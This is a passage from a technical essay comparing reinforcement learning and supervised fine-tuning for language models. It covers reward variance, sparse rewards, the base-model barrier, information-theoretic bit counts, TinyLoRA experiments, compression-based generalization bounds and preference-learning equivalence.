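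On NarrativeQA, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of an input's reward and the change in that reward was 0.48 for RL and 0.05 for SFT. On IMDB, a set of film reviews where most inputs either had varied rewards or already scored well, the correlation was 0.72 for both. Across the seven datasets, RL did worse relative to SFT when a larger share of inputs had rewards that initially varied little. RL with default settings reached an average training reward of 0.101 on NarrativeQA, and the usual remedies (a higher learning rate, a higher sampling temperature or a bonus for varied output) did not improve it. Running SFT first raised it to 0.537.

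These figures from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small and current instruction-tuned models rarely continue a question instead of answering it. But the problem returns on hard enough tasks. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), ordinary GRPO solved only about 35 per cent of a set of hard problems within 16 attempts each. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints of models in GRPO training and found a correlation of −0.86 between relative performance and the share of problems with no correct rollout. This is weak evidence of causation, since a weaker checkpoint will both score lower and fail more problems completely.

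### Accurate rewards that barely differ

The theorem concerns variation in the reward, so it also applies to models that already answer reasonably well. Suppose a trained reward model gives a language model's three most likely answers the scores 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The ranking may be perfect, but training on it is slow. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the time to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

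$$\big(\text{average reward variance over the training prompts}\big)^{-1/3}$$

A small initial gradient alone would not prove that learning is slow, because the gradient could grow quickly once training began. The 2025 paper rules this out by showing that the higher derivatives are also small.

Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. It depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which true quality improves arbitrarily slowly. There is also a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but raises quality quickly, because it scores a single good answer much higher than all the others.

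Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A strong public reward model stood in for human judgement, and its scores counted as the true reward. They trained five further reward models to imitate it, and built another by squeezing the true rewards together without changing their order. After normalisation to a common scale, the results on Pythia's own answers were:

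| Reward used for training | Accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained reward models | 0.59–0.66 | 0.31–0.63 |
| True reward, squeezed | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.26 |

The squeezed reward raised true quality much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes over the data, one of those models even raised it more than the true reward did. The advantage did not last, because training on an imperfect reward for long enough makes true quality level off earlier and sometimes fall. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with a measure that averaged variance and accuracy.

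The main experiments used RLOO, a policy-gradient method that subtracts a baseline from the reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, so its advantages stay the same if every reward in a group shrinks by the same factor. This should make GRPO less sensitive to uniformly small differences in reward. But it cannot distinguish between responses that receive the same reward, and it magnifies noise in nearly equal scores.

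Reward variance also depends on the language model, since a reward model may give clearly different scores to one model's likely answers but similar scores to another's. In tests with four public reward models and several language models from the Pythia and Llama families, the best reward model varied with the language model. One of the four produced the highest variance for every language model, and its own score rose fastest during training, but true quality did not rise as fast because the reward model was too inaccurate.

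### Groups with no correct answer

So far the gradient has been exact. In practice RL estimates it from rollouts, and if all the rollouts in a group fail, the estimate is zero. The chance that a group of $G$ rollouts contains at least one correct answer is $1-(1-p)^G$:

| Pass rate $p$ | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | Rollouts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 2,995 |
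| 0.01 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% | 299 |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% | 29 |

The last column is roughly $3/p$. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which trains with groups of 16, gives the same figure of 299 for $p = 0.01$ and concludes that group size must grow in inverse proportion to the pass rate.

At low pass rates, training consists of long stretches without a signal and occasional strong updates. GRPO gives a correct rollout an advantage of about +2.65 if it is the only correct one in a group of eight, compared with +1.73 if two are correct. A lucky guess on a hard prompt therefore affects training more than a sound solution to an easier one.

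*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tested GRPO training when every prompt is uninformative. It used 190 competition problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had solved either in all of 512 attempts or in none. The advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the updates, so training mainly held the model near its starting point. Even 512 failures do not prove that a problem is out of reach, since a model with a 0.001 chance of success on each attempt would fail all 512 about 60 per cent of the time.

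### The base-model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) works out how many rewards RL needs when the base model seldom finds the answer. In the paper's setting, an answer has $N$ steps with $k$ choices at each, and every prompt has exactly one correct answer. The reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for any other. Training adjusts only a final linear layer over fixed features. The main assumption is that some weight vector of length 1 scores each correct next step at least $\gamma$ above every alternative, provided the earlier steps are correct. A larger margin $\gamma$ makes the task easier to learn.

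Let $\alpha$ be a lower limit on the probability of sampling the correct answer to a prompt, and $\varepsilon$ the error that training should reach on prompts that meet this limit. If the learner may score only one answer per prompt, a variant of policy gradient needs a number of updates of order

$$\frac{1}{\alpha\,\gamma^2\,\varepsilon}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Maximum-likelihood training on the correct answers, which uses the SFT loss, needs about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ examples. RL therefore takes about $1/\alpha$ times as many, which is the average number of samples it takes to find one correct answer. Failed samples teach nothing here, because the update multiplies the gradient by a reward of 0 and uses no baseline.

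If several answers per prompt can be scored, the learner needs only about $(1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ rewards. It first tries an answer from the current model, and if that is wrong, it draws more from a mixture of the base model and random guesses. These extra draws are needed on fewer prompts as the current model improves. With $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.01$, the number of rewards falls from $10{,}000/\gamma^2$ to $200/\gamma^2$.

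These bounds apply to prompts on which the base model has at least probability $\alpha$. To bound the error over all prompts, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile:

$$Q(\varepsilon) = \sup\Big\{\alpha : \Pr_x\big[\,q(y^*(x)\mid x)\le \alpha\,\big]\le\varepsilon\Big\}$$

Here $q(y^*(x)\mid x)$ is the probability that the base model $q$ gives to the correct answer, and $Q(\varepsilon)$ is the lowest such probability that remains after setting aside the fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts where it is lowest. Suppose a base model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 on 95 per cent of prompts and does no better than random guessing on the other 5 per cent. Then $Q(0.1) = 0.2$, and RL can reach an error of 10 per cent efficiently. But $Q(0.04) = k^{-N}$, the chance of guessing every step correctly, because an error of 4 per cent requires solving some of the prompts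 on which the base model only guesses. The base model's average accuracy, 19 per cent, does not show this difference.

The number of rewards needed to reach error $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/Q(\varepsilon)$, which is the base-model barrier. A base model trained on $n$ correct answers can reach an error of about $1/(\gamma^2 n)$. To go well below that error, RL may need a number of rewards that grows exponentially with answer length. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved that, up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm with the same access to the base model can do better on the hardest tasks of this kind. This is a worst-case result, so success on easy prompts may still carry over to hard ones in a particular task.

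A synthetic experiment illustrates the barrier. Answers had 128 steps with 32 choices each, and the prompts clustered around 32 centres. For four of these centres, the base model gave the correct answer a probability below $10^{-12}$. After 4,000 updates with 1,024 fresh prompts each, RL had raised the probability of a correct answer for the centres that started higher, but it was still about zero for these four.

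Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, reached a related result by counting sampled answers and rewards separately. They describe the base model by its coverage coefficient:

$$C = \sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the KL-penalised objective and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the base model. If $\pi^*$ almost always gives one particular answer, and the base model gives it with probability 0.001, then $C$ is about 1,000. In the worst case, an algorithm must draw about $C$ samples unless it scores a sizeable share of all possible answers. The KL penalty sets a ceiling on this cost, because it limits how far $\pi^*$ can move from the base model.

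The number of rewards, in contrast, need not depend on $C$. Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling draws many answers from the base model but obtains rewards only for answers that differ enough from those already scored. This saves money when a reward requires a human expert or a slow formal proof check, though the model still has to generate all the samples.

This seems to conflict with the base-model barrier, which also limits the number of rewards, but the papers make different assumptions about the reward. Foster and colleagues assume that differences in reward are a linear function of a limited number of features, so the score of a poor answer also helps predict the scores of other answers. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu use an all-or-nothing reward, where a failure rules out only one answer among $k^N$. A program that checks only the final answer is closer to the all-or-nothing case.

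### Rewards for single steps

An outcome reward scores only the complete answer, while a step reward, also called a process reward, scores each step as the model produces it. If an answer has five steps with ten choices at each, a random guess gets all five right with probability $10^{-5}$, so a learner with an outcome reward needs 100,000 attempts on average to see its first success. With a step reward, the learner finds the correct first step after ten attempts on average, keeps it, and searches for the second, so the whole answer takes about 50 attempts. A sixth step would raise the average for the whole answer to 1,000,000 attempts with an outcome reward and 60 with a step reward.

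In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's bounds, step rewards reduce the worst-case number of rewards needed from about $(k^N + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ to about $(Nk + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$. The base model also no longer needs a reasonable probability of producing the whole answer, only of producing each next step when the previous ones are correct. In the synthetic experiment, step rewards raised the average probability of the correct answer on the four centres where outcome rewards had failed.

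Foster and colleagues found a similar reduction in the number of samples needed when an algorithm can explore from partial answers. If the best policy makes each of $H$ tokens at most twice as likely as the base model does, coverage per token is at most 2, while coverage of the whole answer can be as large as $2^H$. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) proves a comparable gap for a binary tree of choices with depth $H$. Starting from random guesses, learning with an outcome reward takes at least on the order of $2^H/H$ samples, while learning with the paper's step-based reward takes at most on the order of $H\log(H/\varepsilon)$.

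All these gains depend on a reliable source of step rewards. Many practical methods estimate the value of a step by completing the answer from that step several times and counting successes. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested such methods on a task that the base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved. The model had to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes each, to a given endpoint. Plain RL failed. VinePPO, which estimates step values from the model's own completions, also failed because every completion from every step scored 0.

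Another method estimates step values with a separate, stronger model. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two such models, which solved about 65 and 85 per cent of the hard problems. Both gave different values to different steps about half the time or more, but the trained model still never solved the task, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the stronger models behaved too differently from the model in training. A fourth method, which rewards at least one success among several attempts, also left accuracy at zero. All four methods worked on an easier graph with three branches of three nodes, where the model's starting accuracy was about 20 per cent. Prakash and Buvanesh tested one small model and had to write several of the implementations themselves.

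### What larger groups and curricula change

Larger groups are more likely to include a success, but they do not increase the expected plain policy gradient. Under GRPO, they give hard prompts somewhat more weight. At $p = 0.01$, a prompt's average weight is about two and a half times as large with groups of 64 as with groups of eight.

Larger groups also do not produce more correct answers per rollout. At $p = 0.01$, 512 rollouts should yield about five correct answers, whether they are split across 64 prompts with eight rollouts each or eight prompts with 64 each. Larger groups help when the total number of rollouts also grows. *BroRL* (2025) raised the number of rollouts per problem into the hundreds and reported further gains after additional training steps had stopped helping.

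An option that takes less compute is to discard prompts on which all rollouts earn the same reward and sample others until the batch is full. Every prompt in the batch then contributes to the update. But as *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, the model must still generate complete rollouts for the discarded prompts. The method in that paper instead predicts the pass rate before any rollouts and keeps prompts of intermediate difficulty. Both approaches save effort by training on problems the model can already sometimes solve, so the hardest problems are left out until training on other problems improves the model enough to solve them sometimes.

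A curriculum that starts with easier problems can reduce both difficulties because it raises the pass rate. *h1* (2025) treats success on a long problem as the product of successes on its steps. When training starts directly on problems with $H$ steps, the improvement from an exact gradient shrinks exponentially with $H$, and the batch size needed to achieve a fixed fraction of that improvement from samples grows exponentially with $H$. Under the paper's assumptions, lengthening the problems gradually makes the total number of samples needed polynomial in $H$ and is equivalent to rewarding every step.

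According to *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025), training in $K$ stages gives such an exponential saving if each stage needs about the $K$-th root of the number of attempts that direct training would need. In the example above, five stages of about ten attempts each replace 100,000 attempts, because each stage starts from what the model learned in the previous one.

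When there are no easier problems, a trainer can make hard ones easier by supplying the beginning of a reference solution. *Max Out GRPO Signal* adjusts its length for each problem to keep the pass rate near a chosen target, and many problems that had given no signal became learnable. This method needs written solutions, as SFT does, and they could also be used for a short phase of SFT before RL.

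In Prakash and Buvanesh's graph task, success depended on which easy problems were mixed with the hard ones. When the training data included an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes, plain RL learned the hard task and eventually solved about 85 per cent of the hard problems. Graphs with two branches of five nodes did not help, because the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. Graphs with five branches of two nodes also failed, because the model could solve them by looking up a single connection and never learned to backtrack. In both failed mixtures, the training reward levelled off near 0.5, the reward for solving all the easy problems and none of the hard ones.

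## How much information a label and a reward carry

The previous section measured how many rollouts RL needs when the pass rate is low. We can also compare a label with a reward by counting the bits of information in each. An SFT label contains far more bits, but the count doesn't measure what the information is about, and RL can improve a model substantially with very few bits.

### One label and one reward

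An event of probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and rarer events carry more. Suppose a prompt has one correct answer, to which the model gives probability $p$. A label reveals that answer and carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. A pass-or-fail reward reveals only whether the sampled answer was right. Averaged over both outcomes, it carries the binary entropy of $p$:

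$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Pass rate $p$ | Bits in the label | Average bits in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

At $p = 0.001$, a success carries 9.97 bits, as much as the label, because it reveals the same answer. But only one rollout in a thousand succeeds, and each failure carries 0.0014 bits, so about 870 rollouts carry as much information as one label. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's bounds, RL needed more samples than maximum-likelihood training by a similar factor, $1/p$.

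On average, a label carries at least as much information as a reward, because anyone who knows the correct answer can work out the reward. The reward appears to carry more at $p = 0.9$ only because the table compares the reward's average with a single case for the label. The label carries 0.15 bits when the model's favoured answer is right and at least 3.32 bits when it is wrong. If that answer is wrong one time in ten, the label averages at least 0.47 bits.

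### Whole answers and groups of rollouts

The bits in a worked solution are the sum of the bits in its tokens. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman wrote with colleagues at that company in 2025, puts typical training text at about one bit per token, so a 500-token solution carries about 500 bits. Most of them have little to do with being correct. If $p$ is now the total probability of all correct answers, the bits in a correct solution $y$ split into two parts:

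$$-\log_2 \pi(y\mid x) = \underbrace{-\log_2 p}_{\text{that it is correct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log_2\frac{p}{\pi(y\mid x)}}_{\text{which correct answer it is}}$$

At $p = 0.01$, fewer than 7 of the 500 bits separate correct answers from wrong ones. The other 493 distinguish this solution's method and wording from those of other correct solutions. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post with short proofs for a toy model, likewise finds that a correct example carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits about the task. According to the post, this holds only if someone else supplies the example. A learner that has to find it by sampling needs about $1/p$ rollouts, so it gets less than one bit per rollout.

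*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) counts $k \cdot H(p)$ bits for a group of $k$ rollouts on one prompt with pass rate $p$. With eight rollouts and a pass rate of 0.25, that is 6.5 bits. This count is too high when only one final answer is right, because rollouts with the same final answer must receive the same reward. *sft v rl* shows that a group with $M$ different final answers carries at most $\log_2(M+1)$ bits, since either one of the $M$ answers is right or none is. Eight rollouts therefore carry at most 3.2 bits, and eight different guesses among 1,000 equally likely answers carry only 0.09 bits.

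These limits apply to a single pass-or-fail reward per answer. If a checker marks each of $T$ tokens right or wrong, the limit rises to $T$ bits.

### The case that RL is informationally poor

A policy-gradient update changes billions of weights, so it may seem to carry far more than one bit. Thinking Machines shows why it doesn't. The update for one rollout is $G = A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $A$ is the advantage. The gradient vector is very long, but it depends only on the model and the sampled answer. The advantage is the only part that depends on the reward function $R$, so given the training history,

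$$I(G;R) \le H(A)$$

where $I$ is the information that the update carries about $R$, and $H(A)$ is the entropy of the advantage. If the advantage can take $B$ different values, this is at most $\log_2 B$ bits, whatever the length of the rollout. If every rollout fails, it is zero. SFT receives information from every token, so for answers of a few thousand tokens, the post estimates that RL absorbs about 1,000 times less information per token.

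Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) makes the same comparison for frontier models, but with pretraining, which uses the same loss as SFT. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A partly trained model can already predict much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining.

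For RL on reasoning tasks, Ord assumed rollouts of more than 10,000 tokens, so one reward per rollout gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on competition problems, and a later version used 23,000. For agents working on tasks that take people more than an hour, Ord guessed that a rollout takes a million tokens, so the reward gives less than one bit per million tokens. Low pass rates reduce these figures further. At $p = 0.01$, a reward carries 0.08 bits, so the figure for reasoning tasks falls to 0.000008 bits per token.

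Ord checked the pretraining estimate against the size of GPT-4, assuming $10^{12}$ parameters of about 30 bits each and $10^{13}$ training tokens. This gives the model room to store 3 bits per token. Thinking Machines cites measurements in which networks stored only about 2 bits per parameter, which would lower the limit to 0.2 bits per token. That is still about 2,000 times Ord's figure for RL on reasoning tasks.

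Ord points out that all these numbers are upper bounds, that graded rewards could carry more information, and that much of the text in pretraining has little value. He guesses that RL's lack of information limits the breadth of its improvements: it can take a model very far on the tasks it trains on, while next-token prediction improves thousands of skills that nobody selected.

### Why a small adapter is enough for RL

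If RL supplies few bits, the change it makes to the model should fit in little space. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) makes this testable. It freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains only a correction,

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant, $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. The number $r$ is the rank. At rank 1, the smallest possible, Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trained parameters instead of 8 billion. At 2 bits each, they can hold about 6 million bits.

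Thinking Machines trained this model with RL on about 10,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, with 32 answers to each. At one bit per answer, the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. Using the limit for groups with one right answer lowers this maximum to about 50,000 bits. The rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger project with 5.3 million rollouts, carried fewer than 6 million bits.

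Rank-1 LoRA reached the same accuracy as training all the weights, both on MATH and on the school word problems of GSM8K. With SFT on two larger datasets, low-rank adapters matched full training at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. High-rank adapters continued to match it. The experimenters tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, so poorly chosen learning rates do not explain the difference.

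These results are consistent with the bit count but do not establish it, because rank 1 would also suffice if the useful change to the model were simple, however much information the rewards carried.

### Few bits, but relevant ones

According to Morris and colleagues, RL can work with a small update because the few bits it receives all concern success. For the earlier prompt "What is 17 × 24?", a demonstration that computes 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 teaches the method, layout and wording together, and the SFT loss doesn't distinguish which of these made the answer right. In RL, if a phrase is equally common in right and wrong rollouts, the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel out over many groups. A habit that makes success more likely, such as checking the last addition, gets more increases than decreases.

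*What Should SFT Learn?* (Gu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that demonstrations mix the two kinds of content. Its method compares the probability that the base model gives each token of a solution with and without the question. If the question raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, it explains 85 per cent of the token's bits, and the token gets a large weight. A connecting word that is equally likely either way gets no weight. The method did better than standard SFT and earlier reweighting methods in mathematics and programming. This evidence is indirect, because the weight also shrinks when the current model gives the token a low probability, and ignoring unlikely tokens is already known to help in mathematics.

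### Thirteen trained parameters

To find out how small an update can be, Morris and colleagues built TinyLoRA, which adds a very small correction to each weight matrix $W$:

$$\text{correction} = U\,\Sigma\,M\,V^{\top}, \qquad M = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the strongest directions of $W$ (two of them in the main experiments), and the small matrices $P_i$ are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$. All the weight matrices in the network can share the same $v_i$, so an update to the whole network can consist of a single number. Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each take up 26 bytes.

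The main test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GSM8K. RL was GRPO with four rollouts per problem and three passes over the data, and SFT trained on the dataset's solutions. From a reported starting accuracy of 76 per cent, the results were:

| Trained parameters | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL. But the 76 per cent starting point is doubtful, because the paper's results table gives 88.2 per cent for this model before training and 76.0 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter version. If 88.2 per cent is right, RL on 13 parameters raised the score by about 3 points instead of 15, and SFT lowered it.

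Results on harder problems depend less on this figure. RL on MATH raised the model's average on six benchmarks from 40.3 per cent to 50.1 when training 13 parameters, 53.2 when training 196, and 55.2 when training all 7.6 billion. The 40.3 and 55.2 averages come from an earlier study, so small differences in testing could affect the comparison.

The model family matters more. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested TinyLoRA more widely and found the same pattern. With four parameters, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a standard set of 500 MATH problems by 6.9 points. The scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B changed by at most 1.9 points with up to four parameters.

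Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They also suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs, and that the tiny update mostly changes its style, for example by making its answers longer. On either explanation, 13 parameters are enough to bring out an ability the model already has, which is a much smaller change than learning a new one.

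Another weakness of the comparison with SFT is that the SFT answers came from the dataset, so they were off-policy and written in a style unfamiliar to the model. That alone could lower the accuracy of a model that already solved most of the problems. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT on the model's own answers might behave differently. Using those answers would be a fairer test of whether SFT needs more capacity.

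One later result suggests that the source of the text matters more than the number of bits. In on-policy distillation, a student model samples its own answers and a teacher model scores every token, so the signal is dense but the text comes from the student. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained TinyLoRA adapters this way on mathematics. These reached rewards about 10 per cent higher on average than adapters trained directly with RL for the same number of steps. A tiny adapter can therefore use a dense signal well, at least when the teacher is an RL-trained version of the same base model.

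### Signal and noise

In a more general form of the same argument, SFT provides a lot of information with a low signal-to-noise ratio, while RL provides a little with a high one. This would explain why RL can improve a strong model within a few updates but cannot teach a language from scratch, which takes far more information. If the argument is right, RL's gains should also stay close to the rewarded task.

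A single RL update is very noisy. If a rollout has one decisive token and 999 that make no difference, all 1,000 get the same advantage, and the updates on the 999 average out only over many rollouts. In SFT on someone else's solutions, the updates on those 999 tokens steadily pull the model towards the author's wording until it has learned that wording. This pull hurts SFT because the wording doesn't affect whether the solution is correct, and more data of the same kind does not remove it.

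If the solutions are the model's own correct answers, that pull disappears. On any one prompt, the expected first update of rejection-sampling fine-tuning then points in the same direction as the plain policy gradient. So irrelevant tokens alone cannot explain why RL might do better than repeated rounds of this fine-tuning. The explanation would have to involve the use of wrong answers, the weights on different prompts, or the noise in each update.

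In a more speculative version of this account, the loss landscape has narrow valleys inside wider ones. Noise in pretraining would keep the model from settling into the narrow valleys, while RL's cleaner signal would let it settle into one that suits the rewarded task. The idea is based on the sudden improvement that follows a cut in the learning rate late in pretraining. It is still a conjecture for RL, and measuring gradient noise in RL and supervised fine-tuning on the same task would be a natural way to test it.

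### Whether bits limit the speed of learning

If each rollout carries at most $b$ bits, learning something that takes $B$ bits requires at least $B/b$ rollouts. Whether this limit matters depends on $B$.

The difference between a label and a reward matters for arbitrary facts. To memorise a random number between 1 and 1,000, a learner needs one label, or about 500 guesses on average if it is told only whether each guess is right or wrong. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* confirmed in 60 small training runs on a similar task that labels were far more efficient than rewards.

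The limit hardly matters when the base model already has a good method and only has to use it more often. Suppose a model solves problems in one of four styles, one of which succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. Identifying the best style takes two bits of information, and about 25 rollouts in each style would usually be enough. Using that style then helps on every prompt, whereas memorising an answer helps on only one.

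The TinyLoRA results look much more like this second case. In Morris and colleagues' GSM8K runs, three passes over 7,500 problems with four rollouts each produce 90,000 rewards, which could carry up to 90,000 bits. The 13 trained numbers hold 208 bits, so the final model kept almost none of that information.

Kulkarni and colleagues show more directly how far GRPO is from the limit. They replaced GRPO with Bayesian optimisation, a search method that fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far and uses that model to choose the next one. For each setting of up to four TinyLoRA parameters, the search received only the number of problems solved out of 256. The search overtook GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 answers on average, while a typical GRPO run used 101,000. It had therefore received only about eight counts, each carrying at most 8 bits.

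Part of the search's advantage comes from how accuracy was measured. The comparison scored the answer the model gives when it picks the most likely token at each step, which the search could optimise directly and GRPO could not. The gains were also small, averaging 1 to 3 points, and the search lost its advantage as the number of parameters grew. Still, GRPO needed about 50 times as many answers as the search to reach the same accuracy, so something other than bits per reward was limiting it.

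The total number of bits is also limited, because on a fixed set of prompts all the information in the rewards comes from the answer key. If the key lists 10,000 whole numbers below 1,000, it carries fewer than 100,000 bits, however often training repeats the prompts. Once the model has found the right answer to a prompt, every later reward on that prompt is predictable. Those rewards can still improve the model, because they show which of its own solutions reach the known answer. That improvement comes from computation, and a count of bits doesn't measure its speed.

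### From a small update to a guarantee

A small update also limits how much the model can memorise, which makes it possible to prove that the model generalises in the weakest sense, to new prompts from the same source as the training prompts.

The proof starts with a single update chosen before anyone sees the data. Let $m$ be the number of training prompts. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the update's average reward on them exceeds its true average by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2mt^2}$, if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Training, however, picks an update because it does well on these prompts, so the guarantee has to cover every update it might have picked. At most $2^C$ updates have a description of exactly $C$ bits. Setting $2^C e^{-2mt^2}$ equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ gives

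$$t = \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The gap between training and true reward is therefore small whenever $C$ is much smaller than $m$. With 456,285 prompts, an update of 3 million bits gives $t \approx 1.5$, which is useless because accuracy cannot exceed 1. An update of 7,726 bits gives $t \approx 0.077$. *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Bridgewater AIA Labs, 2026) estimates that a penalty of about 0.1 with 500,000 prompts requires an update of a few kilobytes, over 500 times smaller than a rank-1 LoRA adapter.

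Zhu, Alur and Kang turned this into a bound for language models, whose answers are random even when the prompt is fixed. They draw random noise in advance, add it to the model's token scores and take the highest. This gives each token the same probability as ordinary sampling, but the noise no longer depends on the model, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it as well. With $n$ answers per prompt, the true average reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no lower than the measured one minus

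$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The term $2\ln C$ pays for not fixing the length of the description in advance.

To get a small $C$, they trained Qwen3.5-4B by RL with a rank-64 adapter. They then distilled the result into a TinyLoRA student with 3,984 trained parameters and rounded each parameter to one of five values. The compressed updates took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's.

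The proof does not favour RL over SFT, because it does not depend on how training produced the update. An SFT update of the same size and training accuracy would have the same guarantee. Without the distillation step, the bounds fell by 15 per cent on average.

The compression bound gives a weaker guarantee than an ordinary test. Testing on 4,096 prompts held out of training gives a margin of about 2 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, whatever the size of the update. The bound is useful for explaining why a model with billions of weights need not overfit, because it shows that the model's change from the base model is too small to store the answers to hundreds of thousands of prompts. It does not extend to prompts from a different source, so Zhu, Alur and Kang rely on labelled tests for those. In those tests, nine of the twelve transfers between subjects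 had a guaranteed accuracy above the base model's, and training on mathematics helped in all three other subjects.

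## Why the two methods can share an optimum and still end up apart

Isolating the effect of the training method requires giving both methods the same information, which preference data make possible. An annotator picks the better of two answers to a prompt. A trainer can then fit the language model directly to these choices by maximum likelihood, or fit a reward model to them and train the language model against it. The direct route is called offline because it uses a fixed set of comparisons. The other is called online because the reward model scores fresh answers from the language model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved that both routes give the same model under idealised assumptions, but the online route did better in the paper's experiments.

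### Why the two routes should agree

The proof starts from the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that an annotator prefers one answer depends on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Fitting a reward model means finding the function $r$ that makes the observed choices most probable.

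Any language model also defines a reward function, $\log \pi(y\mid x)$. If we substitute this for $r$ and fit it to the same choices, we train the language model directly. DPO (direct preference optimisation), a widely used offline method, uses $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ instead, which also ties the model to a reference model.

The critical assumption is that reward models and policies can represent the same reward functions. Fitting either one then means optimising the same criterion over the same set, so the best reward function $\hat r$ equals $\log\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the directly fitted policy.

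The RL stage maximises the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, which is higher when answers are more varied. The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\exp \hat r(x,y)$. Since $\hat r = \log\hat\pi$, this policy is $\hat\pi$.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and annotators prefer A in 80 of 100 comparisons. The reward model fits this with a reward difference of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, because $\sigma(1.39) = 0.8$. RL with an entropy term of weight 1 then makes A four times as likely as B, which gives A probability 0.8. Direct fitting sets $\pi(A)/(\pi(A)+\pi(B))$ to 0.8 and gives the same policy. If a KL penalty of weight 1 replaces the entropy term, and the reference model gives A probability 0.2, both methods raise that probability to 0.5. Without either term, RL would always answer A, so the equivalence holds only for the regularised objective.

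The theorem also assumes that both routes reach their exact optimum. The version with a reference model further requires the policy class to contain the policies that best fit the comparisons.

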